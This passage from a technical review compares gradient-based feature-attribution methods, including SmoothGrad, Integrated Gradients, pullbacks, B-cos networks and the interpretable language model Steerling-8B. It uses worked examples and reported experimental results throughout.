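where C is the classifier's output for one class. Potyka and colleagues call the scores *locally quantitatively faithful* if e(h)/‖h‖ goes to zero as h does. It would not be enough for the error itself to go to zero, because that happens with any scores at all. The error has to vanish faster than the change that causes it.

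Their Proposition 4 shows that only the gradient meets this condition. The gradient meets it because the condition is the textbook definition of a gradient. If scores s met it as well as the gradient g, then changing feature i by a small amount t would give two predictions that differ by t·|s_i − g_i|, which can't be more than the sum of their errors. So |s_i − g_i| is at most that sum divided by t, which goes to zero as t does, and s_i must equal g_i.

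Proposition 5 adds that the gradient's error eventually becomes negligible next to that of any other method. (With several features, this needs an exception for changes where both methods make the same prediction, since their errors are then equal.) For example, the function x² has a gradient of 2 at x = 1. We can compare it with a rival score of 1.9:

| Change in x | Change in output | Error of the gradient | Error of the rival |
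|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.002001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |

The gradient's advantage grows for smaller changes, as the proposition predicts. But for a change of −0.1, the rival is exactly right and the gradient is not. The propositions apply only in the limit of very small changes, and they assume that a score should predict the effect of a change. They prove that the gradient is the right measure of sensitivity, but they don't establish whether sensitivity is what the user wants to know.

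Potyka and colleagues make the same assumption in their experiments. They trained logistic regression, which applies a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum, on three medical and banknote datasets, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by weight. The gradient's rank correlation was 1.000 on all three, which was guaranteed because the gradient of logistic regression is the weight vector times a positive number. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, scored between 0.976 and 1.000. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored between −0.073 and 0.272, and they conclude that its scores can be highly misleading. But Shapley values measure contribution, so a feature with a large weight should get a small Shapley value if its value is close to average. A low correlation with the weights is therefore not evidence of a mistake.

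Potyka and colleagues also respond to the complaint about noise. They attribute it to discrete data such as words and integer pixel values, where even the nearest neighbours are a step apart, and argue that a faithful method should reproduce any abrupt changes in the model. The first point is less convincing than the second, because Smilkov and colleagues had moved between two images in arbitrarily small steps and the derivatives still fluctuated.

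### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred network

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Averaging and differentiating give the same result in either order, so this average is also the gradient of an average:

average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇f̃(x), where f̃(x) = average of f(x + ε)

The function f̃ is the network's output averaged over the noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, in *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, call it an implicit surrogate because SmoothGrad's users never build it or check how well it classifies. As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's result approaches the exact gradient of this surrogate.

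The surrogate can behave quite differently from the network. With unit noise, SmoothGrad gives scores of (0.86, −2.83) for the small network y = 4h1 − h2 + 5h3 at the input (2, 1). The blurred surrogate returns 2.79 for that input, while the original network returns 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the *explanation gap* as the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

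G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The raw gradient has a gap of zero because its surrogate is the network itself.

They then rewrite the gap in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a function as a sum of waves, where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Differentiating sin(ωx) gives ω·cos(ωx), so the gradient magnifies each wave by its frequency. Parseval's theorem allows us to add up squared differences over frequencies instead of inputs, which gives

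G(f, f̃) ∝ ∫ ω²·|f̂(ω) − f̃̂(ω)|² dω

where f̃̂ is the Fourier transform of f̃. Because of the factor ω², removing a fast wave can change the gradient enormously even if the wave hardly affects the output.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x) shows how large the effect can be. Its derivative, 1 + 5·cos(50x), swings between −4 and 6. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes almost all of the wave and leaves f̃(x) ≈ x, whose derivative is 1. This changes the output by at most about 0.1 but the derivative by up to 5. The mean squared difference is 0.005 for the outputs and 12.5 for the derivatives, which is 50² times as large.

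Srinivas and Fleuret had used the same kind of wave, and the same mathematics, to argue that a gradient can be arbitrary. The blurred derivative is more useful if the wave is an accident of training, but it is wrong if we want to know what this function does near this x.

The surrogate argument does not cover every attribution method. Scores can be the gradient of some function only if x1's score changes with x2 at the same rate as x2's score changes with x1. For f = x1·x2 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of x1·x2/2. The score for x1 then changes with x2 at a rate of x1/2, and the score for x2 changes with x1 at a rate of x2/2. These rates differ unless the inputs are equal, so no function has these scores as its gradient. Integrated Gradients therefore has no surrogate in the strict sense, and the explanation gap is undefined for it.

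### Expected frequency

Even where a surrogate exists, it is usually hard to obtain, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the saliency maps. They replace each score in a map with its rank, break the map down into waves across the width and height of the image, and average the power at each frequency over all directions. After scaling the total power to 1, they calculate the *expected frequency*:

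EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A grainy map has a high EF and a smooth one a low EF. If three-quarters of a map's power is at frequency 2 and a quarter is at frequency 10, its EF is 4. A method that removed the finer wave would bring this down to 2.

Their proxy for the explanation gap is the difference between the EF of the raw gradient's map and that of the method's map:

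ΔEF = |EF(raw gradient) − EF(method)|

The frequencies in the gap describe how the network's output varies as pixel values change, while those in its proxy, EF, describe how the scores vary from one pixel to the next across a single map. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem for images whose neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. It links the strength of the network's highest frequencies to the strength of the highest frequencies in its gradient map.

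The proof replaces the network with a simplified model of very wide networks and considers one training image and one image to be explained. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's assumption about neighbouring pixels rules out sharp changes in the image, such as edges. They justify ΔEF by showing that, as one parameter of the simplified model changes, ΔEF and the gap grow at the same rate. This makes ΔEF a plausible indicator of the gap, but it doesn't establish that a map with a small ΔEF has a small gap.

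### Whether the noise is real

The argument against smoothing is strongest if the graininess of a raw gradient map reflects something the network does. Mehrpanah and colleagues believe it does, because they trace the graininess to the network's reliance on fine detail.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues had found a different source of noise while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and its values at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated. Discrete data can't be the cause, because the input is continuous.

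In a randomly initialised network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is provably 1/2^L. Each gradient is a sum over the open paths, meaning those whose units are all on. Typically, half the units in each layer are on for one input and a quarter are on for both, so each layer halves the fraction of one input's open paths that are also open for the other. After ten layers, that fraction is about one in a thousand.

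Skip connections slow this decay considerably. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside it, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. At 100 layers it is about 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's new contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

Shattered gradients are correct derivatives of a function whose slope keeps changing. In that sense the noise is part of what the network computes, as Mehrpanah and colleagues maintain, and SmoothGrad hides it. But Balduzzi and colleagues found this noise in untrained networks. A grainy map alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses fine detail to classify images, since some of the grain could be left over from the random initial weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering, and their theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

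The evidence from trained networks doesn't match the theory of shattering very well. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the frequencies in the gradient map. Skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, and batch normalisation increased them much more. But Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured variation across one map. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave reconciling the results to future work.

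### Training a smoother network

If the grain comes from the network, one can change the network instead of the explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with a blurred version. In practice they use SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z; β) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(β·z))

The parameter β controls how sharp the bend is, and the function approaches a ReLU as β grows. The slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between z = −0.22 and z = 0.22 when β = 10, and between z = −2.44 and z = 2.44 when β = 0.9. The network uses this activation both throughout training and afterward, so its raw gradient describes the model that makes the predictions.

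They trained plain convolutional networks with different values of β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On average, the raw gradient's EF rose with β on all three datasets, as they had predicted. They then compared seven methods on two of the Imagenette networks, and on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B16) that others had trained on ImageNet. Each cell below gives the EF, averaged over 1,000 images, followed by ΔEF in brackets. Only relative values are meaningful.

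| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network (β = 0.9) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 (0) | .202 (0) | .263 (0) | .222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | .286 (.104) | .196 (.005) | .247 (.017) | .221 (.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | .396 (.007) | .205 (.003) | .253 (.010) | .221 (.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 (.090) | .202 (.000) | .294 (.031) | .222 (.000) |
| DeepLIFT | .394 (.005) | .204 (.002) | .254 (.009) | .224 (.003) |
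| Grad-CAM | .293 (.097) | .177 (.025) | .133 (.130) | .181 (.041) |
| LRP | .394 (.005) | undefined | .282 (.019) | undefined |

(The preprint gives Grad-CAM's EF on ResNet-50 as 1.133. This is a misprint, which the published version corrects to .133.)

The first two columns show the main result. SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's map smoother but introduces a ΔEF of .104. Training with SoftPlus makes the raw gradient's map even smoother, with an EF of .202 and no gap. SmoothGrad has little left to remove from the SoftPlus network's map, and its ΔEF falls to .005.

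Because ReLU networks learn faster, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network in this comparison once it reached a set validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. This cap makes the networks comparable but hides any difference in how accurate they could become. When they removed it and trained for about 200 epochs, smoother activations led to lower validation accuracy. In the position paper, they describe the loss as minor and infer that much of a network's complexity comes from design choices and isn't necessary for the task. Sharper activations still tended to give grainier maps in these longer runs, but the trend was less clear.

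Nor does SoftPlus guarantee a smooth network. The position paper expects a lower β to restrict the functions that a network can represent, but the weights can undo the restriction. For any positive k,

SoftPlus(k·z; β)/k = SoftPlus(z; k·β)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its bend ten times sharper. The smoothness of the maps therefore depends on the weights found in training and has to be checked for each new network. In the transformer, the effect reversed slightly. A ViT trained with ReLU had a raw-gradient EF of .239, against .248 for one trained with GELU, a smooth alternative. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that their simplified model may not suit transformers.

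Smoothing in training also explains a different model from the one we started with. If a hospital already relies on a ReLU network, the gradient of a new SoftPlus network doesn't explain the old network's decisions. The hospital can test the new network and use it instead. It could do the same with SmoothGrad's surrogate, by running the old network on many noisy copies of each scan and averaging the outputs. SmoothGrad would then estimate the raw gradient of the system in use.

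### What ΔEF leaves out

The zeros in the first row of the table follow from defining faithfulness as closeness to the raw gradient, so the measure can't reveal anything wrong with the raw gradient. In the saturated example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the raw gradient attributes none of the output to x, but its gap is still zero.

ΔEF also doesn't depend on where the scores fall. If we moved every score in a map 50 pixels to the right, wrapping around at the edge, EF would stay the same. The map could highlight a wall instead of the dog next to it and still have a ΔEF of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this invariance as an advantage over comparing maps pixel by pixel. It does help when measuring graininess, but it is a serious weakness in a measure of faithfulness.

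This helps explain some odd results in the table. On the ReLU network, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have ΔEFs of .007 and .005, although they measure contribution and can give very different scores from the gradient. Guided backpropagation has a smaller ΔEF than SmoothGrad there, although, unlike SmoothGrad, it nearly ignores the later layers. Its ΔEFs of zero on the SoftPlus network and ViT-B16 probably have a simpler cause. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and these networks have none, so the software may just have returned the raw gradient.

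The results also don't fit the idea that modified methods work by removing high frequencies. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation and LRP produce maps with a higher EF than the raw gradient map. ΔEF is an absolute difference, so it treats an increase in EF the same as a decrease. Grad-CAM fits the idea best, with the largest ΔEF on three of the four networks.

### One model, several neighbourhoods

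In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a more favourable account of the same averaging. They treat an explanation as a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The user chooses a distribution of altered inputs and a measure of error, and the explanation is the linear model with the smallest average error over those inputs.

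A linear model has the same gradient, w, everywhere. If the error is the squared distance between the two models' gradients, the w that minimizes the average error is the mean of the network's gradients at the altered inputs. For inputs with added Gaussian noise, that mean is SmoothGrad, and it becomes the raw gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If the altered inputs lie on the line between zero and the actual input, the same approach gives Integrated Gradients, and shrinking that line towards the input gives gradient times input.

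LIME, SHAP's sampling method and occlusion also fit the framework. They switch features on and off and compare outputs instead of gradients. Han and colleagues exclude Deconvnet, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT because these don't approximate the network in the way the framework requires.

SmoothGrad's scores are therefore both the exact gradient of a surrogate and the best linear summary of the original network over a wider area. Whether they are unfaithful depends on the size of the change that the user has in mind. For f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x) at x = 0, the raw gradient is 6 and the blurred gradient is about 1:

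| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by raw gradient | Predicted by blurred gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 3 | 0.5 |

The raw gradient predicts the effect of the smallest change much better than SmoothGrad does, but it is much worse for larger changes. In the small network, results for larger changes are mixed. Setting x1 to zero raises the output by 3, while the raw gradient predicts a fall of 6 and SmoothGrad a fall of 1.7. Setting x2 to zero raises the output by 5, and the raw gradient predicts exactly that, while SmoothGrad predicts a rise of 2.8.

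Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be best for every neighbourhood. An explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must still, at some input, have an error at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all possible inputs. It therefore does badly in any neighbourhood that includes that input. If the network is itself linear, this minimum error is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. For any other network, the theorem applies to the raw gradient as much as to SmoothGrad, so it doesn't justify using either one in all cases. It is, however, a reason to state the neighbourhood along with the scores, which SmoothGrad's users can do by reporting the noise level.

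### Complete scores and local questions

The raw gradient has a clearer advantage over methods whose scores must add up. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its definition of completeness also allows many baselines, whose outputs are averaged. It defines a method as linear if it scores each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each.

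"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" examines whether complete and linear attribution scores can settle a question about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. It treats this as a test between two hypotheses and measures the worst-case rate at which a user correctly accepts each one. For someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin, the two rates add up to 1. According to its main theorem, no one who relies on complete and linear scores can beat that total if the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions.

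Two functions of one input are enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x = 2:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. But near x = 2, raising x raises A and lowers B. The gradients, 1 and −1, reflect this difference. The score does not, because it depends on the total change from the baseline, and B rises more before x = 1 than it falls afterwards. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that one can fix a model's behaviour near the input and still obtain any score by changing the model further away.

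The theorem concerns the worst case, but the errors can also be common. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score provably disagrees with the sign of the derivative between a quarter and half of the time.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores could predict both the direction of the effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random.

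The image results weaken the case for the raw gradient. They tested local behaviour, which the gradient should describe well, but it failed when the change was a tenth of a single pixel's range. Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results for changes from 1% to 50%. Below 1%, rounding errors hid any change in the output.

They recommend choosing an exact question and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this at least 92% of the time for one feature. Ten features changed together would need roughly 20,000 trials, so the approach soon becomes impractical for whole images.

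Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. As printed, the proposition uses one size of change for a whole class of models, which fails for some classes. For example, the functions 0 and K·x² both have a gradient of zero at x = 0, but K·x² exceeds any threshold within a fixed distance of 0 if K is large enough. The guarantee holds if the size of the change can depend on the model, or if there is a limit on how sharply the models can curve.

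Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this difficulty into a general result. They imagine a user who knows only what type of function the model is and sees its prediction for one input, followed by an explanation. The explanation is *informative* if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because a function with that gradient can still take almost any value a short distance away.

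The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small everywhere, or if the developer certifies that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues studied tabular data and left images to later work. Their result is a better reason to train smoother networks than the appearance of the maps, because the raw gradient of a network with limited curvature describes the model over a distance that could matter in practice.

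## The weights a network applied, set against its gradient

The case for the raw gradient assumes that an explanation should describe how changing the input would change the output. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) ask instead which weights the network applied to the input it received. In a linear model, the two questions have the same answer because the gradient is the weight vector. They argue in a paper revised in 2026 that the answers can differ in a deep network, and that the applied weights are the better explanation.

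### The pullback

If we leave biases aside, we can write a network's output for a given input as

f(x) = W(x)·x

The weights W depend on the input x because the network contains gates, which are factors computed from x that scale the signals passing through. Satkiewicz and colleagues call the row of W(x) for the chosen output its *pullback*. They compute it by running backpropagation while treating every gate as a constant.

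The gradient contains a further term, which comes from the product rule. For a single input, it is

f′(x) = W(x) + W′(x)·x

The second term accounts for how the weights change with the input. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input almost never switches a unit on or off, so this term is zero and the pullback equals the raw gradient. The same is true of max-pooling.

The weights a network applied differ from its gradient when the gates are smooth. The SiLU function, which many language models use, is z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) acts as the gate. At z = −2, the gate multiplies the input by 0.119, and the unit returns −0.238. But the derivative there is −0.091, which has the opposite sign from the gate.

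Both numbers are correct. If z rises from −2 to −1.9, the gate opens slightly to 0.130 and the output falls to −0.247, as the derivative predicts. If the gate had stayed at 0.119, the output would have risen to −0.226. So the derivative describes how the output would change if z increased, while the weight is the factor by which the unit multiplied the z it had.

The weight measures contribution better than the derivative does. Multiplying the weight by z gives the output, −0.238, while multiplying the derivative by z gives +0.182. LRP-z already uses the weight, because it replaces each unit's slope with its activation divided by its summed input, which for SiLU is the gate. In a network of linear layers and activations like these, the pullback times the input therefore gives the same scores as LRP-z.

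The exact pullback of a smooth network is a modified backward rule. It is the gradient of a surrogate, the linear function we get by freezing every gate at its current value. Apart from biases, the surrogate returns the same output as the network for the input being explained, but it responds differently to changes in that input.

### More than one set of weights

The equation f(x) = W(x)·x does not determine W(x) uniquely. For example, a network that multiplies its two inputs, f = x1·x2, outputs 6 at the input (3, 2). We can treat either input as the gate and the other as the signal, or divide the roles equally, and each choice gives a different W(x).

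| Reading | Weights for x1, x2 | Weights times inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x1 is the gate | (0, 3) | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| x2 is the gate | (2, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| half of each | (1, 1.5) | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Raw gradient | (2, 3) | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The first three readings all reproduce the output, but they divide credit among the inputs in completely different ways. The gradient is unique, but here its scores add up to twice the output.

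Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a gate. In transformers, Satkiewicz and colleagues treat the attention weights as gates, although the network computes these from the input too. A pixel that mattered only because it redirected attention therefore receives no attribution for that effect. The choice is reasonable because it follows how engineers describe the architecture, but the function alone doesn't determine it. Two networks that compute the same product with the gate and the gated factor swapped would have different pullbacks, so the method lacks implementation invariance.

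### Softening the gates

On a ReLU network, the exact pullback is the raw gradient, so it is just as noisy. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore add a second step for these networks, changing the gates only in the backward pass. They replace a ReLU's all-or-nothing gate with Φ(z/τ), where z is the unit's sum, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ, which they set to 0.6, controls how gradually the gate opens. A unit with a sum of 0.3 then passes back 69% of its signal instead of all of it, and a unit with a sum of −0.3 passes back 31% instead of none. In max-pooling, positions with values just below the maximum also receive a share of the signal.

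The reason given for softening the gate is that a network may detect an object through many units, some of which fall just short of switching on for a particular image. A hard gate deletes those units from the explanation, and a tiny change in the image can bring them back. If a unit's sum is normally distributed around its current value z with standard deviation τ, the unit is on with probability Φ(z/τ). If the sums also vary independently of one another, the softened pullback approximates the average pullback over similar inputs.

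For example, in the small network from the earlier sections, the input (2, 1) gives hidden sums of 1, 3 and −1, so the softened gates are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.05.

| | Scores for x1, x2 | Scores times inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pullback (the raw gradient) | (3, −5) | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Softened pullback | (2.57, −4.57) | 5.14 − 4.57 = 0.57 |

The softened weights no longer reproduce the network's output of 1. They also send some signal through h3, which was off. For a network with one hidden layer, like this one, softening gives exactly what SmoothGrad would give with infinitely many copies and noise of about 0.42 in each input. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, because units that share inputs don't vary independently.

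Softening is therefore a post-hoc modification in the full sense, and it gives up the property that made the pullback appealing. Satkiewicz and colleagues stress that softening leaves the forward computation and the predictions unchanged. The same is true of guided backpropagation, and it doesn't show that the explanation matches the model.

### Testing the exact and the softened versions

They tested both steps on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG-11) and a transformer, PVT. They substituted the pullback for the gradient in four procedures: a single backward pass, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the weights as well as the image) and one they call ascent. Ascent moves the image five steps in the direction of the gradient or pullback, recalculating it at each step, and uses the total change in the image as the explanation.

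Five measures gave 60 comparisons. Infidelity measures the squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes after patches of the image are replaced with random values. Focus measures whether the scores fall on the right image in a mosaic, and maximum sensitivity measures how far a map shifts under slight noise. The other two measures correlate the scores with the effects of altering parts of the image. Pullbacks did better in 46 comparisons and worse in 7, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in the other 7.

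The experiments test softening and the exact pullback separately, on different kinds of network. The exact pullback equals the gradient on the convolutional networks, so every difference from the gradient there comes from softening. The transformer's gates were not softened, so its differences come from the exact pullback.

| Network | Change tested | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
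| ResNet-50 | softening | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| VGG-11 | softening | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| PVT | exact pullback | 13 | 4 | 3 |

(The text of the paper gives five worse and two unclear for PVT, but its confidence intervals and its totals agree with the figures here.)

Softening produced the largest improvement. In a single backward pass on ResNet-50, it cut infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0, whereas SmoothGrad reached 66.9. On PVT, the exact pullback cut infidelity from 8.9 to 6.3 and improved focus from 0.557 to 0.617, but the map became slightly less stable and one of the two correlations fell. The paper therefore has stronger evidence for softening, which modifies the gradient, than for the exact pullback, which uses the weights the network applied.

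The transformer, PVT, uses GELU, a smooth gate similar to SiLU. Making the gate half as steep in the backward pass worsened all five measures. Making it twice as steep improved four of the five, in both the single pass and the ascent, although most of the changes were small. If the measures tracked fidelity to the applied weights, the exact gate should have scored best.

The softened scores also do better on infidelity for a reason that has little to do with mechanism. Random patches are large changes, and under Han and colleagues' framework, a score averaged over a neighbourhood should predict their effects better than the raw gradient does.

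Ascent improved most consistently when pullbacks replaced gradients, doing better in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its infidelity fell by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet-50, 3.3 on VGG-11 and 2.8 on PVT. After ten steps of pullback ascent towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich, while gradient ascent mostly adds noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues count such pictures as an important part of their evidence, but a recognisable beak makes an explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful. Following the pullback would always raise the output if the weights stayed fixed, but they change with the input. At z = −2, for example, a SiLU's positive weight points towards larger z, where the output is at first lower.

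Pullbacks did worst on the correlation measures. On both VGG-11 and PVT, SmoothGrad with ordinary gradients had the highest monotonicity correlation, which relates the size of the scores to how much the output varies. Pullback maps were also less specific to the class, a property left out of the 60 comparisons. With ascent on ResNet-50, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an average correlation of 0.212 for pullbacks and 0.002 for gradients. The classes may share visual features, as the paper suggests. The pullback keeps negative weights, which is probably why its maps still vary far more by class than the nearly identical maps of the z+ rule. The baselines were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientShap, a sampling method based on Shapley values. They did not include LRP, the method most closely related to the pullback.

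### Training the weights to be readable

A different response is to design the network so that its applied weights make a good explanation without any adjustment. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, accept that the linear summary of a ReLU network is accurate. Their complaint is that people can't interpret it, and that methods which produce clearer pictures often do so at the expense of faithfulness. They replace the weighted sum in each unit with

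‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B penalises weights that point away from the input.

If the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weights are (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0.8. An ordinary unit returns 4, and a unit with B = 2 returns 5 × 0.8² = 3.2. Only weights that point in the same direction as the input, (0.6, 0.8), reach the maximum of 5. The network can therefore produce a large logit only if the weights in every layer line up with their inputs. Training rewards large logits for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify that class.

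Each unit still has applied weights, |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)·w. In the example these are (0, 0.8), and their dot product with the input (3, 4) is 3.2. Multiplying the layers' applied weights together gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network. Applied to the input, W(x) reproduces the logits exactly, because Böhle and colleagues removed the biases, along with the ReLUs, batch normalisation and max-pooling.

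This explanation is a pullback, not a gradient. The example unit's gradient is (−0.384, 1.088), because raising x1 turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output. The applied weights give x1 a score of zero, because its entry in w is zero. But the gradient times the input also adds up to 3.2, so even here an exact sum doesn't determine which explanation is right. B-cos training adds a reason to expect W(x) to look like something recognizable. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, likewise observes that a ReLU network can be rewritten in the same form, but its weights don't generally align with the input.

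The cost in accuracy on ImageNet was small:

| Architecture | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet's accuracy to 74.4%. The B-cos transform increased training and inference time by up to 60%. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the explanations better at locating the object. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues later extended the method to transformers and reported accuracy similar to that of conventional models.

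Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations on a nine-image version of the grid test that preceded DiFull. W(x) scored nearly perfectly and beat the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM on the same networks. This is good evidence that the maps are specific to a class, although this test, unlike DiFull, lets the network use evidence from neighbouring images. The maps also showed that some neurons respond to watermarks, which could mislead a classifier if they appear only in images of some classes.

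### Concepts inside a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), makes the broadest case for this approach. They work at the company Guide Labs, and one of them, Julius Adebayo, led the work on randomising weights. They argue that post-hoc methods can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimises only prediction. Users usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The gradient would estimate this well if the model were nearly linear over the whole change, but training doesn't encourage that and users may be unable to check it. Tests that remove words create inputs unlike the training data, which is the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks.

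They add that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, so even a faithful explanation describes only the model that training happened to produce. That matters to someone studying the task, but it isn't a fault for someone who needs to explain the model in use. The claim about guarantees is also too strong if taken literally, because of Potyka and colleagues' proof about the gradient and small changes. It is fair when applied to the effect of removing a word.

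Madsen and colleagues consider a model inherently interpretable only if the variables named in the explanation take part in computing the output and the scores predict what happens when someone changes those variables. Training must have covered such changes. The variables must also have accurate descriptions in words and account for most of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder must be reported. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that a person could understand every neuron in such a model.

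Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Before the output layer, a concept module splits the final hidden state h into three vectors:

h = k + u + ε

The vector k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The vector u is the same kind of sum over some 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

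The three parts add up to h exactly because ε is defined as h − k − u, so they would do so even if k and u were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant remainder would make the split uninformative, and they train the model to keep the remainder small. By their measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the logit before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. But these figures include the unlabelled concepts, which have no description in words. The measure also adds up absolute values, which can hide cancellation. If the labelled concepts contributed +50, the unlabelled ones −49 and the remainder +9, the logit would be 10 and the concepts would account for 92% of it by this measure, although their net contribution would be only 1.

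To measure how much the constraint hurts performance, they trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the penalty is small and the same at every scale, and that their measures of interpretability improve with scale. The trend is encouraging, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the concept library is the same size in every model. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. As they point out, this holds back the smallest models and makes the later improvement look steeper.

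Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Among open models released between 2023 and early 2025, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) scored lower, while LLaMA 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) scored higher. These models also differ in their training data, so the gaps don't isolate how much capability is lost by making a model interpretable. A more direct sign of that loss is that the model still has a remainder, ε. Removing ε would have sent every prediction through the concepts, but doing so in a smaller trial reduced capability so much that the full model kept it. The approach also required labeling more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts.

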